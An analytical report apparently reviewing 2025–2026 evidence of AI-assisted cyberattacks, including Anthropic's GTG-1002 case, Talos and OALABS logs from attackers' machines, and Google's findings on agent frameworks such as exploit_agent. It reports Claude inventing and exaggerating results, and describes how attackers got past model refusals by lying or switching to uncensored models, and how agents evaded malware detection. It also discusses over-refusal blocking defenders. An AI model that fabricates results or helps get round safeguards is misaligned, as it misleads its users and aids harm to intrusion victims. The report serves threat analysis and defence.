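Human operators approved the move from looking around to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords to reach other systems, and the final choice of what to take. Technology24foryou's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reports that Anthropic put the number of critical decisions made by people at perhaps four to six per campaign. In one example from Anthropic, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, while a person spent five to twenty minutes. Afterwards, the operators seem to have handed their access to other teams for longer-term spying.

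The operators relied mostly on existing open-source penetration-testing tools and wrote their own code to connect them to Claude. Exploit development was only one stage of the operation, and Anthropic says the operators relied very little on advanced exploits.

### Invented results

Claude often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Such false reports can waste a lot of an intruder's time, and trying a bad password on a well-monitored system may give them away.

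Anthropic says the operators had to check every claimed result carefully, and it considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It doesn't say how often Claude was wrong, how many hours the checking took or whether any intrusion failed because of it. This checking is also hard to reconcile with the examples above, since nobody can carefully check four hours of an unreliable agent's work in two minutes. Perhaps the operators did most of their checking elsewhere, or often approved results without much checking and found out later which were false.

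The errors also make the evidence less reliable, because Claude wrote the operation's documentation and an investigator who relied on it would repeat its exaggerations. This may be why Anthropic counts only the intrusions that it validated itself.

### What "80 to 90 percent" measures

Anthropic estimated that AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work independently, and that people contributed 10 to 20 percent of the total effort. It based the estimate on the operation's speed, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity in its records. At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2025), Anthropic called this speed "simply impossible to match" for human hackers. Claude also took in far more data than it wrote out, from which Anthropic inferred that it was analysing stolen files rather than writing explanations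 for people.

The rate of several requests a second is good evidence that nobody was typing the individual commands. It is weaker evidence about who or what was making the decisions, because an ordinary script can send requests that fast too. Better evidence of Claude's role comes from the conversations, where Anthropic could see Claude choosing a next step based on the last result. Anthropic published only a summary of those conversations.

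Anthropic doesn't define a unit of tactical work, and the AI's share depends heavily on which unit is used. If an agent runs 900 scans and a person makes five decisions, the AI did over 99 percent of the work by number of actions. The AI's share of the time in Anthropic's two examples is between 86 and 99 percent. People did all of the work if only the decisions to break in and to take data count. The published figure doesn't exactly match any of these calculations and is probably an overall judgement by analysts who had read the records.

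The records also leave out some of the human work, such as any programming the operators did by hand, their discussions about whom to attack, and the later spying by other teams. Counting all of this could well raise the human share above 20 percent.

The percentage supports only the claim that a small number of people kept several intrusions going at once while spending little time on each. It doesn't measure success, because an agent could do 90 percent of the work of attacking 30 organisations and get into none of them. It also doesn't show how much Claude added, since nobody knows what the same operators would have achieved in the same weeks with ordinary scripts and a few more colleagues.

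### The dispute

Security researchers disagreed about the report. According to CyberScoop, some thought it confirmed existing fears about AI-enabled hacking. The British researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that it contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses and file fingerprints that other companies can look for in their own networks. He also said that the techniques were all off-the-shelf. The Stack pointed out that Anthropic had not named any of the open-source tools.

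*Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy* recounts that other sceptics questioned whether coding agents could reliably manage so many steps on their own, and compared the framework with hacking tools that had automated parts of an attack for years. China denied involvement.

Anthropic had already conceded part of this in its report, which describes the tools as standard and the way the operators combined them as new. In June 2026 Guru and colleagues likewise attributed the campaign's high risk score to how an agent chained ordinary techniques together. The two sides largely agree about the techniques but disagree about whether the chaining deserves so much attention. Beaumont's point is most useful to defenders, who can keep using their existing detection methods, while the chaining matters more to anyone estimating how many victims one group can handle.

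The complaint about missing indicators is harder to answer. Anthropic says it notified affected organisations and shared information with authorities and industry partners, so they had something to check, but everyone else had to trust its account. Published indicators would have helped outsiders confirm the intrusions, but would not have settled the argument about autonomy, because an internet address looks the same whether a person or an agent is using it. To settle that, outsiders would need a large sample of the conversations or a log from the operators.

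Anthropic has since changed its practice. In September 2026 Anthropic published indicators for several of its hacking cases.

Another objection is that Anthropic had something to gain. The security specialist Daniel Card dismissed the announcement as marketing, according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Anthropic, which sells AI, argues in the report that the abilities the hackers misused also make Claude crucial for defence, and it encourages security teams to experiment with AI. But it also admitted that spies had used Claude to break into government agencies and that Claude had made up results. Commercial interest can also lead a company to play down misuse, and OpenAI's finding that its models gave hackers no new capability is reassuring to its customers. These interests are a good reason to want outside confirmation, but they don't show that either company's account is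 wrong.

### Anthropic's cases from 2026

Among the Claude accounts that Guru and colleagues examined, the share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year they studied to 56 percent in the second, though they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Hackers asked for somewhat less help with building tools and more with work inside networks they had already entered. Four-fifths of the accounts had used Claude Code, but those that only chatted with Claude were about as risky on average.

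Anthropic's September 2026 report describes several operations that resemble GTG-1002. A Russian espionage group, whose activity matched that of Midnight Blizzard (Microsoft's name for APT29), had agents watch for security products that detected its malware. When one did, the agents altered and rebuilt the malware until it escaped detection. A person still chose each target. In another case, agents did nearly all of the work when suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours.

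The case closest to exploit development is that of GTG-10007, a group of Chinese speakers probably based in Changsha. Two members were undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a security company. The group set up agents to study security products and network devices around the clock. The agents looked for flaws, wrote exploits and tried them on copies of the products in a lab, revising each exploit until it worked. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. This goes well beyond UNC795's code auditor, because the agents tested what they found.

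Testing also reduces the problem of invented results, because it shows whether an exploit actually takes over the lab machine. Anthropic writes that the group confirmed several previously unknown flaws in a major security product this way. The larger figure of more than a dozen refers to "possible" findings, some of which may have been false alarms. Anthropic does not name the product or report that its maker confirmed the flaws, and it published no indicators for this case. The group also tried to exploit the same kinds of devices at government organisations in several countries, but Anthropic doesn't say how many of those attempts used the new flaws.

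The link between an exploit and its victims is clearer in the case of GTG-50029, a French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks. The hacktivist used Claude to develop and debug an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and it worked on at least four victims' sites. The hacktivist broke into at least 14 of the 42 organisations targeted, a higher rate than GTG-1002's, though the targets were probably easier. Anthropic nevertheless concludes that none of the operations in its report depended on an entirely novel technique. The WordPress flaw was new but of a familiar kind, and the change was that one person could find and use it while running dozens of other attacks.

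Anthropic warns that these cases are its most notable and do not represent typical misuse. It also distinguishes how autonomously the AI acted from how much harm resulted, since a human directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. None of the hacking cases involved the company's most capable models, Fable and Mythos, so they only show what hackers did with its less capable ones.

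Usage records are also becoming harder to interpret. For a month, the hacktivist used stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model, and mixed the attacks in with the owners' normal traffic. ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In such cases the account belongs to a legitimate customer, and the AI company has to work out which requests came from somebody else.

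## Prompt logs recovered from attackers' own machines

An attacker's own computer may hold conversations with several companies' models, the resulting programs, lists of targets and stolen files. No single AI company can see all of this. Coding tools such as Claude Code save their conversations on the machine where they run, so anyone who gets into that machine can read what the user asked for and what the model did.

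In August 2026 Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, published a study of many such logs. Talos concluded that safeguards had given little protection and that hackers' results with AI depended largely on their existing skill. The study's case studies only partly support each conclusion.

### How Talos got the logs

The logs come from machines running Claude Code, Gemini, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and Cursor, a code editor with AI built in. Nick Biasini, a senior technical leader at Talos, said in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* that hackers had accidentally exposed them online. The hackers mostly used closed models, which are available only through a service the model's owner controls. Some appeared to be using accounts stolen from businesses.

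Talos sorts the activity into three categories. Some hackers had AI write malware. Others used it to run criminal campaigns on a larger scale. "A lot of actors" used it to look for flaws, either for bug bounties or for other purposes that Talos could not always determine.

Talos doesn't report how many logs or hackers it studied, or how it searched for exposed machines. Its statement that "most actors" got models to comply could therefore mean six out of ten or 190 out of 200. Talos chose its published cases to show the range of what it found, so they are not necessarily typical. The sample also consists of people careless enough to expose their files, who are probably less skilled on average than other hackers, and this is a problem because the study's main finding is about skill.

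Even a complete log needs careful reading, because more than one person may have used the same tool. In June 2026, OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* described over 1,000 sessions from a server that an attacker had taken over. The server's owner had copied the attacker's files before cleaning the machine. The attacker was using a copy of Claude Code stolen from a software developer, and for a time both people used it. The researchers had to sort the sessions by date before they could separate the developer's website projects from the break-ins.

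### Two operators who needed a programmer

In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, many machines send traffic to one target to overload it. One operator in the Talos study had a model write the software for directing those machines. Judging by the questions in the log, the operator knew what the software should do but not how it worked. The operator also seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions already. Talos does not explain how, but the operator may have hijacked them without the model's help or bought access from another criminal.

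The model wrote the basic functions, but then machines failed to connect properly and the program turned out to be too large. The operator could do little except describe each problem and ask for another version. As it became obvious that the machines belonged to other people, the model began to object, and it kept objecting despite repeated attempts to persuade it. The operator could not repair the tool without the model, and now had to argue with the model over every repair. Talos reports no attack that used the tool.

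A French-speaking operator got further, starting from React2Shell, a critical flaw in software for building websites. It was an n-day, meaning the flaw was already public, and code demonstrating it was public too. The operator used AI to pull together the published research and expand the demonstration code into a pipeline, in which a fast scanner picked out websites that probably had the flaw and a slower program broke into them and collected passwords, access keys and source code.

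Talos rates this person as a novice-to-intermediate programmer but an intermediate operator, who could assemble a long list of targets, run scanners at high speed and keep the stolen data in order. The AI seems to have made up for much, but not all, of the missing programming skill. The finished code was brittle and repetitive, it mislabelled vulnerabilities, and some of its features did not work as described. Talos saw no sign of original vulnerability research.

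The pipeline's target list contained 9,180 hosts (computers reachable over the internet), and the output files contain data from 54 targets. That ratio, about 0.6 percent, is a poor measure of the success rate because many of the hosts may never have had the flaw, and Talos doesn't say whether the pipeline reached the end of the list. The operator may have been satisfied with 54, since one company's access keys can open several of its other systems.

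Talos recovered no conversation in this case, so it worked from the tools, their output and the operator's standing instructions to the AI. A settings file approved 121 kinds of command in advance so that the agent would seldom have to ask permission. These files are good evidence of how the operator meant to work with the agent, but weaker evidence of who wrote any particular piece of code or introduced its mistakes. That uncertainty also weakens the rating of the operator's programming skill, which depends partly on code that a model helped write.

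Some of the files are also more reliable than others. The instructions mention a source list of 90 million web addresses, which could have been a boast or a plan. But a separate progress file, which the software used to resume after an interruption, had reached line 18,222,511. This is much better evidence that the operator was scanning on a very large scale.

### A mining business with unbuilt agents

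Talos reports payments for only one of these five operations, run by a Turkish-speaking operator who secretly mined Monero, a cryptocurrency, on other people's computers. This required no exploit, because the computers' owners had left two file-sharing programs open to the internet with blank, default or weak passwords. The operator listed 814 accessible copies of one program. For the other, passwords worked on 68 of more than 8,800 copies tested. At the peak, 582 machines were connected for mining, and the mining service's records show that it paid the operator's wallet.

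The operator used AI throughout the wider collection of servers. In the recovered conversations, the operator asked a model to log in to servers, inspect programs, repair a broken login and schedule routine jobs, but none of these conversations directly connects AI with the mining software. Someone who found the coding tool and the mining software together but did not read the conversations could easily have called this an AI-built mining operation.

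The operator asked a model whether it could direct other AI instances on three servers, and later proposed leaving a server and its AI running permanently and sending the AI general orders through the messaging app Telegram. Another plan divided the work among four AI workers, one each for problem-solving, research, development and writing. Talos found no evidence that the system became operational.

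Talos doesn't explain why. The operator could manage servers and keep a changing set of machines mining, but was weaker at programming. The files contained protocol mistakes, overlapping repair scripts and exposed passwords, and an attempt to make the mining restart automatically worked on relatively few machines. A system of several agents would have been harder to maintain than any of this. The operator may also have lost interest, since the mining already made money. Without the rest of the files, the planning conversations could have looked like the early stages of an AI-run attack system.

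### Agents that did the attacking

A Spanish-speaking operator got an agent working using an existing framework. The operator gave it a name, a memory, a method of working and the persona of a criminal hacker. The operator wrote the persona into files that configured the agent for continuing use, whereas APT31 had put its persona into prompts to Gemini. The operator targeted Telegram Mini Apps, small programs that run inside the messaging app, and the cryptocurrency wallets connected to them.

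The first model refused to look for flaws in one of these apps. The operator argued with it for a long time, then switched to an "uncensored" model, one without the usual trained refusals, which did the work quickly. So the persona did not get the operator past the first model's safeguards and was hardly needed for the second. A criminal persona would also be an odd way to get a model to comply. The operator more likely wanted the agent to behave like a hacker, although Talos has no comparison showing whether the persona made it any better at finding flaws.

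The operator at first guided the agent through its tests, then let it work through a list of apps by itself and write a report on each. In at least one case, the agent copied a database with records of more than 1,300 users and several hundred wallets, and prepared a withdrawal. Talos does not report that any money moved. It also does not rate the operator's skill, so it is hard to say what the operator could have done alone. The operator's guidance in the early tests suggests some knowledge of how to examine an app, but that knowledge may have come from the model.

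Some of this account comes from reports and a diary that the agent wrote. Claude's inflated claims in the GTG-1002 campaign are a reason to be careful with such documents. The apps found among the operator's files are stronger evidence. One was a complete rebuild of a victim's app under a new name, with a private program for administering it. Talos regards the two as a working product that the operator could use to receive users' funds.

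Hephaestus, the fifth case, divided the work among more than a dozen specialised agents, including one that scouted targets and others that handled particular environments such as cloud services. The agents followed 15 numbered playbooks, each covering one stage of an operation. The framework also used services that sell leaked data and internet scan results. According to Talos, it could go from researching a target to securing lasting access without human action, and its operators used it in multiple campaigns over several months.

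Talos concludes that the attackers broke into a series of organisations, mainly in Southeast Asia. It credits the fuller analysis to another publication, probably a report by the security company Oasis Security. ThreatCluster (2026), a site that tracks security reports, lists that report under a title about government and educational institutions in Indonesia. The Talos study gives no count of attempts or failures, so the framework's reliability can't be judged. The leaked data makes it harder still to judge what the agents contributed, because if an old password still works, an agent, a script or a person can easily break in.

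Talos made this claim of unattended operation three months before the press reported Google's finding about Russian-speaking hackers as the first fully automated AI cyberattack. "Fully automated" may mean different things in the two cases. An agent that gains lasting access has not yet stolen or sold anything, and Talos doesn't describe what people did between campaigns. It also doesn't assess the skill of the people who built Hephaestus. Talos expects such frameworks to spread, because AI can write much of the code and agents can then improve it by studying records of earlier runs.

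### Bug hunters, honest and otherwise

Talos puts Hephaestus in its category for vulnerability research and penetration testing, which also includes people who may have broken no law. One of them set up a workspace for a company's private programme on Bugcrowd, a bug-bounty platform. The instructions to the model listed which systems the company did and did not allow people to test, and rewards from $100 to $1,600. The workspace contained more than 40 findings, each with evidence and a draft report. Talos judged that this was a legitimate researcher using AI to do far more work, and it saw several similar cases.

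It is unclear whether a Portuguese-speaking operator, apparently Brazilian, was a criminal or a security consultant. The 64 sessions include test spreadsheets, work on a company's test system and a report attributed to a security company, all of which suggest paid consulting. But the operator also acknowledged that a shared server did not belong to the target, and later had the model test passwords against it. The model also tried around 1.9 million passwords on a website without success, which is consistent with either explanation.

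Other users clearly went beyond ordinary bug hunting. A Chinese-speaking operator had a model retrieve recordings from live surveillance cameras without an account. The model took more than 4,200 actions over two sessions. It also tried to take over the server behind the video service, causing what looked like crashes, but it never gained control and recorded the attempt as a failure.

Talos also found beginners who asked a model to find critical flaws of any kind, then complained when it found little. At least one seemed to want bounty money, and also asked the model to plant a backdoor, a hidden way to get back in later. Even beginners who mean no harm create work for companies, which Talos expects will receive large numbers of low-value reports from senders who can't answer questions about them.

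A safeguard has not failed if a model helps someone test a system with its owner's permission. Because the study includes honest researchers, some of the compliance Talos observed must have been correct. Nobody can work out how much, since Talos cannot always tell who had permission.

### Did the safeguards fail?

Talos writes that, across models and platforms, safeguards "did not provide much protection." In many cases hackers got help simply by lying about who they were or what the work was for. Oasis Security's *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico* (2026), which uses logs from a server involved in attacks on government bodies, reports that Claude refused at first and later cooperated.

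The Talos study also records a fair number of refusals. The model often asked some of the less convincing bug hunters for proof of authorisation before it would continue. In one conversation it agreed to confirm flaws by reading data but would not change anything on a live system. The Portuguese-speaking operator could not get a model to run an exploit against a working website or make a fake form for stealing passwords. But the same person got help with password attacks in other conversations, so the models gave some protection, though inconsistently.

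Talos doesn't count refusals, but OALABS Research counted policy violations, the notices that appear when a safeguard blocks a request. In more than 1,000 sessions, Claude produced nine and Codex produced one, a combined rate of less than one per hundred sessions. The total may leave out times when a model declined in ordinary words. Most of the blocks came when the attacker asked how to make money from stolen data, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026). The break-ins had already happened by then, and the attacker eventually got suggestions.

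The models in the OALABS case were Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, at least one generation behind the best models of the time. Newer models may refuse more requests. OALABS doubts that this would help much, because an attacker could do the same work with a less restrictive model. The Spanish-speaking operator did that. Switching could still hinder an attacker if the replacement is worse at the work, but neither group of researchers measured this effect.

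Exposed machines also reveal little about safeguards that worked, because somebody who asks for malware, gets a refusal and gives up will probably never run a server full of attack tools for Talos to find. Google's records can include such people and make refusals look more effective, but they cover only Gemini. The Talos cases therefore suggest that refusals seldom stopped people who were determined enough to keep going, but they don't show how many others gave up.

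Stricter refusals would also affect people with good reasons to ask. Biasini said models are "in a tough spot" because they have to support professional researchers. In a newsletter, Cisco Talos used the term "safety penalty" for safeguards that block defenders. Its example is from July 2026, when the AI company Hugging Face was dealing with a breach and its main cloud model refused to analyse the evidence. OALABS ran into several blocks from Claude while building a program to sort the attacker's logs. In a note in its report, the editor questions whether even people can reliably tell authorised testing from a real attack.

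### How much skill matters

Talos's second conclusion is that unskilled people can use AI to make something that technically works but struggle to improve it, whereas experts can build powerful attack platforms or find many zero-days. The DDoS operator is a good example of an unskilled user. The evidence about experts is thinner. Hephaestus is the best example of a powerful platform among the five, but Talos gives no independent evidence of its builders' skill, and calling them experts because they built it would be circular. The Spanish-speaking operator's agent found new flaws in several small apps, but Talos doesn't assess that operator's skill either.

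When Talos does rate people's skills, it often separates programming from running an operation. The French- and Turkish-speaking operators were both better at running an operation than at programming. So was the owner of a bulk-mail system, who understood how email providers limit suspicious senders but left nearly all of the software to a model. The system had constant faults, and for the whole recorded period it failed to attach the valid signatures that providers use to check where a message came from. Gmail began to restrict its mail. But the owner knew enough about email to notice when the delivery figures looked wrong, and made the model investigate.

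These cases suggest that AI can replace a good deal of programming skill if the operator knows what to ask for and can recognise a bad result. This fits the evidence better than the broader claim that skill decides the outcome.

The OALABS case is evidence against even this narrower claim. The attacker gave Claude vague instructions and let it research the targets, write exploits and collect data. OALABS thought the attacker lacked much of the necessary technical skill, yet the files document break-ins at at least 14 companies. In a separate report on a Chinese-speaking criminal group it calls UAT-10147, Cisco Talos itself concluded that AI reduces the expertise needed for advanced work after a break-in.

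The targets may account for part of the difference. An unskilled attacker with an agent can attack many companies and needs only a few to have old software or weak passwords, while the DDoS operator needed one particular program to keep working. The published logs don't allow a fair comparison, because no two operators attempted the same task with the same model.

Skill may also matter more after the break-in. Nothing in the OALABS logs confirms that the attacker made any money from the 14 companies. The attacker also used the same Claude installation to edit a CV with their full name and education history. They later confirmed their home internet address to it while investigating a possible break-in on one of their own machines.

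## Attacker-built agent systems found on exposed servers and in intrusions

Most of the people in the Talos and OALABS logs used coding tools that anyone can buy. Some threat actors build their own systems around the models, with written procedures for the agents to follow and programs that carry out the agents' decisions. Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) described several of these systems in September and November 2026. One led to headlines about the first fully automated cyberattack, and another was never built.

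### How investigators come across them

An organisation that discovers a break-in may hire a company such as Mandiant to work out what happened. Its investigators read logs and examine the affected machines, so they see what the intruder left in the victim's network. An attacker's agent system usually runs somewhere else, so investigators usually see only its effects.

Investigators can see much more when the attacker runs the system on the victim's own machines. Doing so benefits the attacker because computing power for AI is expensive and traffic from a respectable company looks less suspicious. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes suspected activity by UNC6508, an alleged China-linked group, which put open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) inside cloud systems it had broken into. No AI company could read the prompts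 sent to these models. In April 2026, another attacker used an exposed access token to set up powerful AI hardware at a victim's expense.

Investigators also find systems on attackers' own servers. Attackers keep their tools and stolen data on staging servers, and send orders to the machines they control from command-and-control servers. Some attackers leave these servers open to anyone who finds the address, and researchers scan the internet for them. Shadowserver Foundation's *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026) announced in November that the foundation had begun daily scans for exposed copies of 15 attack frameworks. Such scans work best on software that researchers already know how to recognise, so they will probably miss many systems that attackers wrote for themselves.

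Both methods are more likely to find operators who are careless or who attack many targets, since more attacks are more likely to prompt an investigation. Finding a system in these ways is good evidence that it exists, but almost no evidence of how many others there are. If 50 groups had built agent systems and three had left their servers open, researchers could describe those three in detail and know nothing about the other 47, which might be much better or much worse.

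An intrusion investigation begins with a victim, so the attack is certain, but investigators may have to guess how much of it an agent did. An exposed server may hold the complete agent system, but it is then hard to show that the system ever broke into anything.

### The six-hour campaign

The September report includes one case in which Mandiant was helping a victim and could see the attacker's agent system clearly. In the second quarter of 2026, a suspected criminal broke into computers that an organisation rented from a cloud provider and used them to attack others. AI agents compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours (The Hacker News, *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours*, 2026). The credentials belonged to third parties, so the organisation Mandiant was helping was more of a launching point than the main target.

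The attacker built the system from simple parts, which the security news site CyberInsider lists as an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and ready-written instructions for the agents. Text files served as playbooks for the operation. The agents scanned other organisations' systems for known kinds of weakness and collected the credentials they found. When something went wrong, they worked out the cause and carried on. They also kept changing the internet address their traffic came from, using only addresses that belonged to the victim, so the traffic looked legitimate.

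An ordinary script without AI could easily collect credentials at this rate, since even 5,000 in six hours would be about 14 a minute. Writing and debugging the script is usually what takes time. The attacker had the agents do much of this work, and built and launched the whole operation in under six hours. GTIG likewise considered the campaign significant for its speed and independence rather than its techniques, which were old.

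The six hours don't include the preparation. Before assembling the system, the attacker had already broken into the cloud infrastructure, which may have taken days or weeks. The attacker also had playbooks ready, written by a person or a model. But the preparation is reusable, and the same person could presumably start a second campaign from another victim's cloud in even less time.

It is also unclear how closely the attacker watched the agents. CyberInsider writes that they needed no "continuous" human input, which could mean that the attacker checked on them every 20 minutes or left them alone for hours. This matters less here than in most cases because the thefts are well established. Mandiant traced them from a real intrusion and did not have to rely on an agent's own account of its success.

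### Recon and its stolen secrets

GTIG found another system, which it calls Recon, on an exposed command-and-control server. The server held instructions for agents, a file of accumulated knowledge, a document about using agents for vulnerability research, and a store for the agents' memory. The system later reappeared as a working dashboard that could organise more than 23,800 stolen secrets, such as passwords and API keys, and check whether they still worked.

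The change from a folder of notes to a working dashboard is good evidence that somebody kept developing the system. The Turkish-speaking miner in the Talos study also drew up plans for several AI workers, but Talos found no sign that they ever ran. Recon's owner got at least as far as building a tool for handling a large amount of stolen material.

The 23,800 figure counts secrets rather than victims, and one careless company can leak hundreds. The secrets may not all have worked, since a validation tool is useful because many stolen secrets have expired. It is also unclear from CyberInsider's account whether the agents stole them. Criminals trade large collections of credentials, so the owner could have bought some or gathered them with ordinary software, and used the agents only to sort them.

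Some of the secrets gave access to AI services. Anthropic has described attackers who used stolen API keys to run Claude at other people's expense. Recon's owner could have done the same, although there is no evidence that Recon ran on stolen keys. Running such a system on the AI keys it finds shifts its costs to innocent customers and spreads its prompts across their accounts.

### The agent that nobody finished

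The third system in the September report existed only as a project. A suspected China-linked espionage group used Gemini to design an automated penetration-testing framework. Its agent was supposed to observe a target, work out what to do next, and do it. The planned tasks were early steps in an intrusion, such as finding which services a computer offers to the internet and interpreting its replies.

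The group planned to use a model to choose which of a computer's services to examine more closely, such as an old mail server in a list of 40. Programs that list the services have existed for decades, so the selection step was meant to be the new part. A person with some experience can do it quickly for one computer but not for 10,000.

The group got no further than trying to build the framework, according to SiliconANGLE, and Google disabled the assets the group was using. The timing alone doesn't show that Google stopped the project. The group might already have been stuck, or it might have continued with another company's model, in which case Google would not have seen the finished product. Google knew about this project only because the group chose Gemini, whereas the other two systems were discovered because of a break-in and an open server.

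In November GTIG again had evidence of a China-linked group building its own automated attack framework, likely for espionage. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) mentions the group but does not link it to the September case. Either it is the same group and the project continued after Google intervened, or at least two espionage groups wanted such a system within a few months.

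GTIG cautioned in September that it had not seen threat actors use a pipeline against real targets to discover and exploit zero-days from beginning to end without people. SiliconANGLE reported this more broadly, writing that GTIG had seen no fully autonomous attack pipelines in real use, a difference that became important ten weeks later.

### What was on the exploit_agent server

The November report centres on exploit_agent, a system GTIG found on an exposed staging server. Its several agents were connected to multiple language models, including frontier models (the most capable commercial ones) and models running locally on hardware the operator controlled. The agents continuously compared the code of popular web applications before and after their makers announced patches. They tried to infer the flaw from the differences, then drafted an exploit and ran it.

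The same server held data stolen from victims. It also held scripts for guessing passwords, exploring a network from the inside, and installing webshells, which are small programs an intruder leaves on a website to send it commands later. One script removed webshells that other attackers had left.

That last script was written to remove rival intruders, so the operator probably expected to attack websites that other people had already hacked. Such websites are likely to be badly maintained. If so, exploit_agent's targets were easier to attack than the technology companies and government agencies that GTG-1002 attacked in 2025.

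The stolen data is the best evidence of real victims, and it leaves little doubt that the operator was breaking into systems. Without it, exploit_agent could have been a student's experiment or the work of an unusually well-equipped penetration tester. Information on the server about the victims pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education.

It is harder to show that exploit_agent carried out the break-ins, because an operator with a password-guessing script, a webshell installer and an AI system on one server could have stolen the data with any of them. None of the three accounts, by Markovic, Otto and Riley (*Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, 2026), links a particular exploit drafted by the agents to a particular French website. They also don't give the number of victims or how often the drafts worked. GTIG's analysts had the server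 and may well have made that link, because they state that threat actors used the system for exploitation, not merely that they could have.

A comment in the configuration file labelled the language model keys as being for the exploit_agent "pilot". The word suggests an early stage of development rather than a mature system that had been running for months, although a pilot can still have real victims.

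GTIG attributed the operation to Russian speakers because the comments in the files were in Russian, and it named no group or state. This limited claim is probably right. One comment told whoever set up the system to put the keys in the file and not in the chat. It reads like a note from a colleague or a coding agent to someone who was expected to know Russian. The comments don't establish the operators' nationality, and a careful attacker could have added them to mislead investigators, but that is less likely because the operators left the server open.

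### Why patches are a good starting point

exploit_agent looked for n-days. GTIG thinks attackers may find it more efficient to point models at these than to hunt for zero-days, because the source material for a patched flaw is finite.

Suppose a web application has 400,000 lines of code and an update changes 60 of them. An agent looking for a zero-day has to search all 400,000 lines, with no guarantee that they contain a usable flaw. It may report false positives, and it has no obvious point at which to stop. An agent that starts from the update has only the 60 changed lines to explain, and the maker has just confirmed that a flaw exists, often describing how serious it is. Many popular web applications publish their code, so the agent can read both versions.

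This narrows the problem to one that language models handle well, because they can read a short change with the surrounding code and suggest what the programmer was worried about. Invented results also matter less, because if a model misreads a 60-line patch, its exploit fails when the system runs it.

But n-days become less useful as owners install the update. An attacker who takes a month to write the exploit will be too late for the best-run organisations, while one who works faster will have more targets. Riley's article gives an example of how short the delay can be. In late August 2026 attackers exploited two flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages office printers, before a patch existed. Within a day of the public disclosure, security researchers, including some at the security company Huntress, had used language models to produce working exploits. Four days after the disclosure,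 a campaign tracked by GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, hit hundreds of organisations. One intrusion went from a first foothold to control of the victim's whole Windows network within minutes.

The researchers know how they made their exploits, so those exploits are solid evidence of speed. The evidence about the attackers is weaker, because those in GreyNoise's campaign are only "believed" to have used language models to build their exploits. Somebody was already exploiting PaperCut before the disclosure, so working attack code existed and other attackers could have obtained it without building their own. A skilled human might also be able to write an exploit in four days.

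Many quickly written exploits don't work. After the developers of the programming language PHP patched two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, and most of them were nonfunctional and probably written by AI, according to Otto. This is a nuisance for defenders, who have to find out which ones are real. These failures may hardly matter to the operator of a system like exploit_agent. If the system runs each draft automatically against many websites, nine failures out of ten would only use some computing time and attract a little attention from the people who run those sites.

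### Was it the first fully automated cyberattack?

The headlines about exploit_agent go further than GTIG's finding. GTIG reported that it had, for the first time, seen threat actors automate both finding and exploiting flaws "without a human in the loop". Otto described this as the first attack that AI ran with no human at any stage of the intrusion. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) announced that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived".

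GTIG's sentence covers only the part of an attack from finding a flaw to using it. Before that, somebody wrote the system, paid for the models or stole access to them, and decided that it should examine popular web applications. After the break-in, somebody or something has to decide what to take and how to profit from it. The scripts for exploring networks and installing webshells may also have run automatically, but ordinary scripts are not agents, and finding them on the server doesn't show who started them.

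The agents' "discovery" was working out what a patch had fixed, which the maker already knew. That is a useful skill, but it is different from finding an unknown flaw. Riley writes that GTIG's September statement had been overtaken, which is correct for the broad version of the statement, covering autonomous pipelines of any kind. The version CyberInsider reported was about zero-days, and nothing known about exploit_agent contradicts it.

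There are several rival claims about which autonomous cyberattack was first. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, by Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, dates the first documented one to September 2025, when Anthropic detected GTG-1002. Anthropic's September 2026 report came out before Google's finding, and The Hacker News' *Claude Used to Automate Exploitation and Data Theft Across Multiple Victims* (2026) described operations in that report as autonomous. Talos had made a similar claim about Hephaestus in August. In the summer, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, apparently without aiming at any specific target, and no human attacker was involved.

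Attacks that run by themselves are much older than language models. The Morris worm spread between computers in 1988 without anybody directing it, and many worms have done so since. But a worm carries exploits that its author wrote beforehand, so it stops working when the flaws they target are patched. Somebody then has to write new exploits, which is what exploit_agent was built to do.

Compared with GTG-1002's agents, exploit_agent was more independent, but over a shorter part of the attack. By GTIG's account, it needed no approval before it launched an exploit, while GTG-1002's operators still wanted a person to decide at that point. But GTG-1002's agents did far more once they were inside a network, including searching the stolen files for intelligence.

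The two groups may also have differed more in how much a failed attempt would hurt them than in what their agents could do. An agent's bad guess could expose a spy who has broken into a ministry, so it makes sense for the spy to check the agent's decisions. Somebody attacking neglected websites loses very little when an attempt fails and can let the agents work alone. The lack of human supervision therefore partly reflects the low risk of attacking such targets, and not only better AI.

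If GTIG has interpreted the server correctly, exploit_agent is the first attackers' system known to have gone from a public patch to a launched exploit without human approval. Another group may have done the same thing earlier on a server that nobody found.

### Speed at the cost of stealth

GTIG expects more of these attacks because the frameworks are easy to start using and to extend with new exploits, and can work on a very large scale. It says that for now they "trade stealth for velocity".

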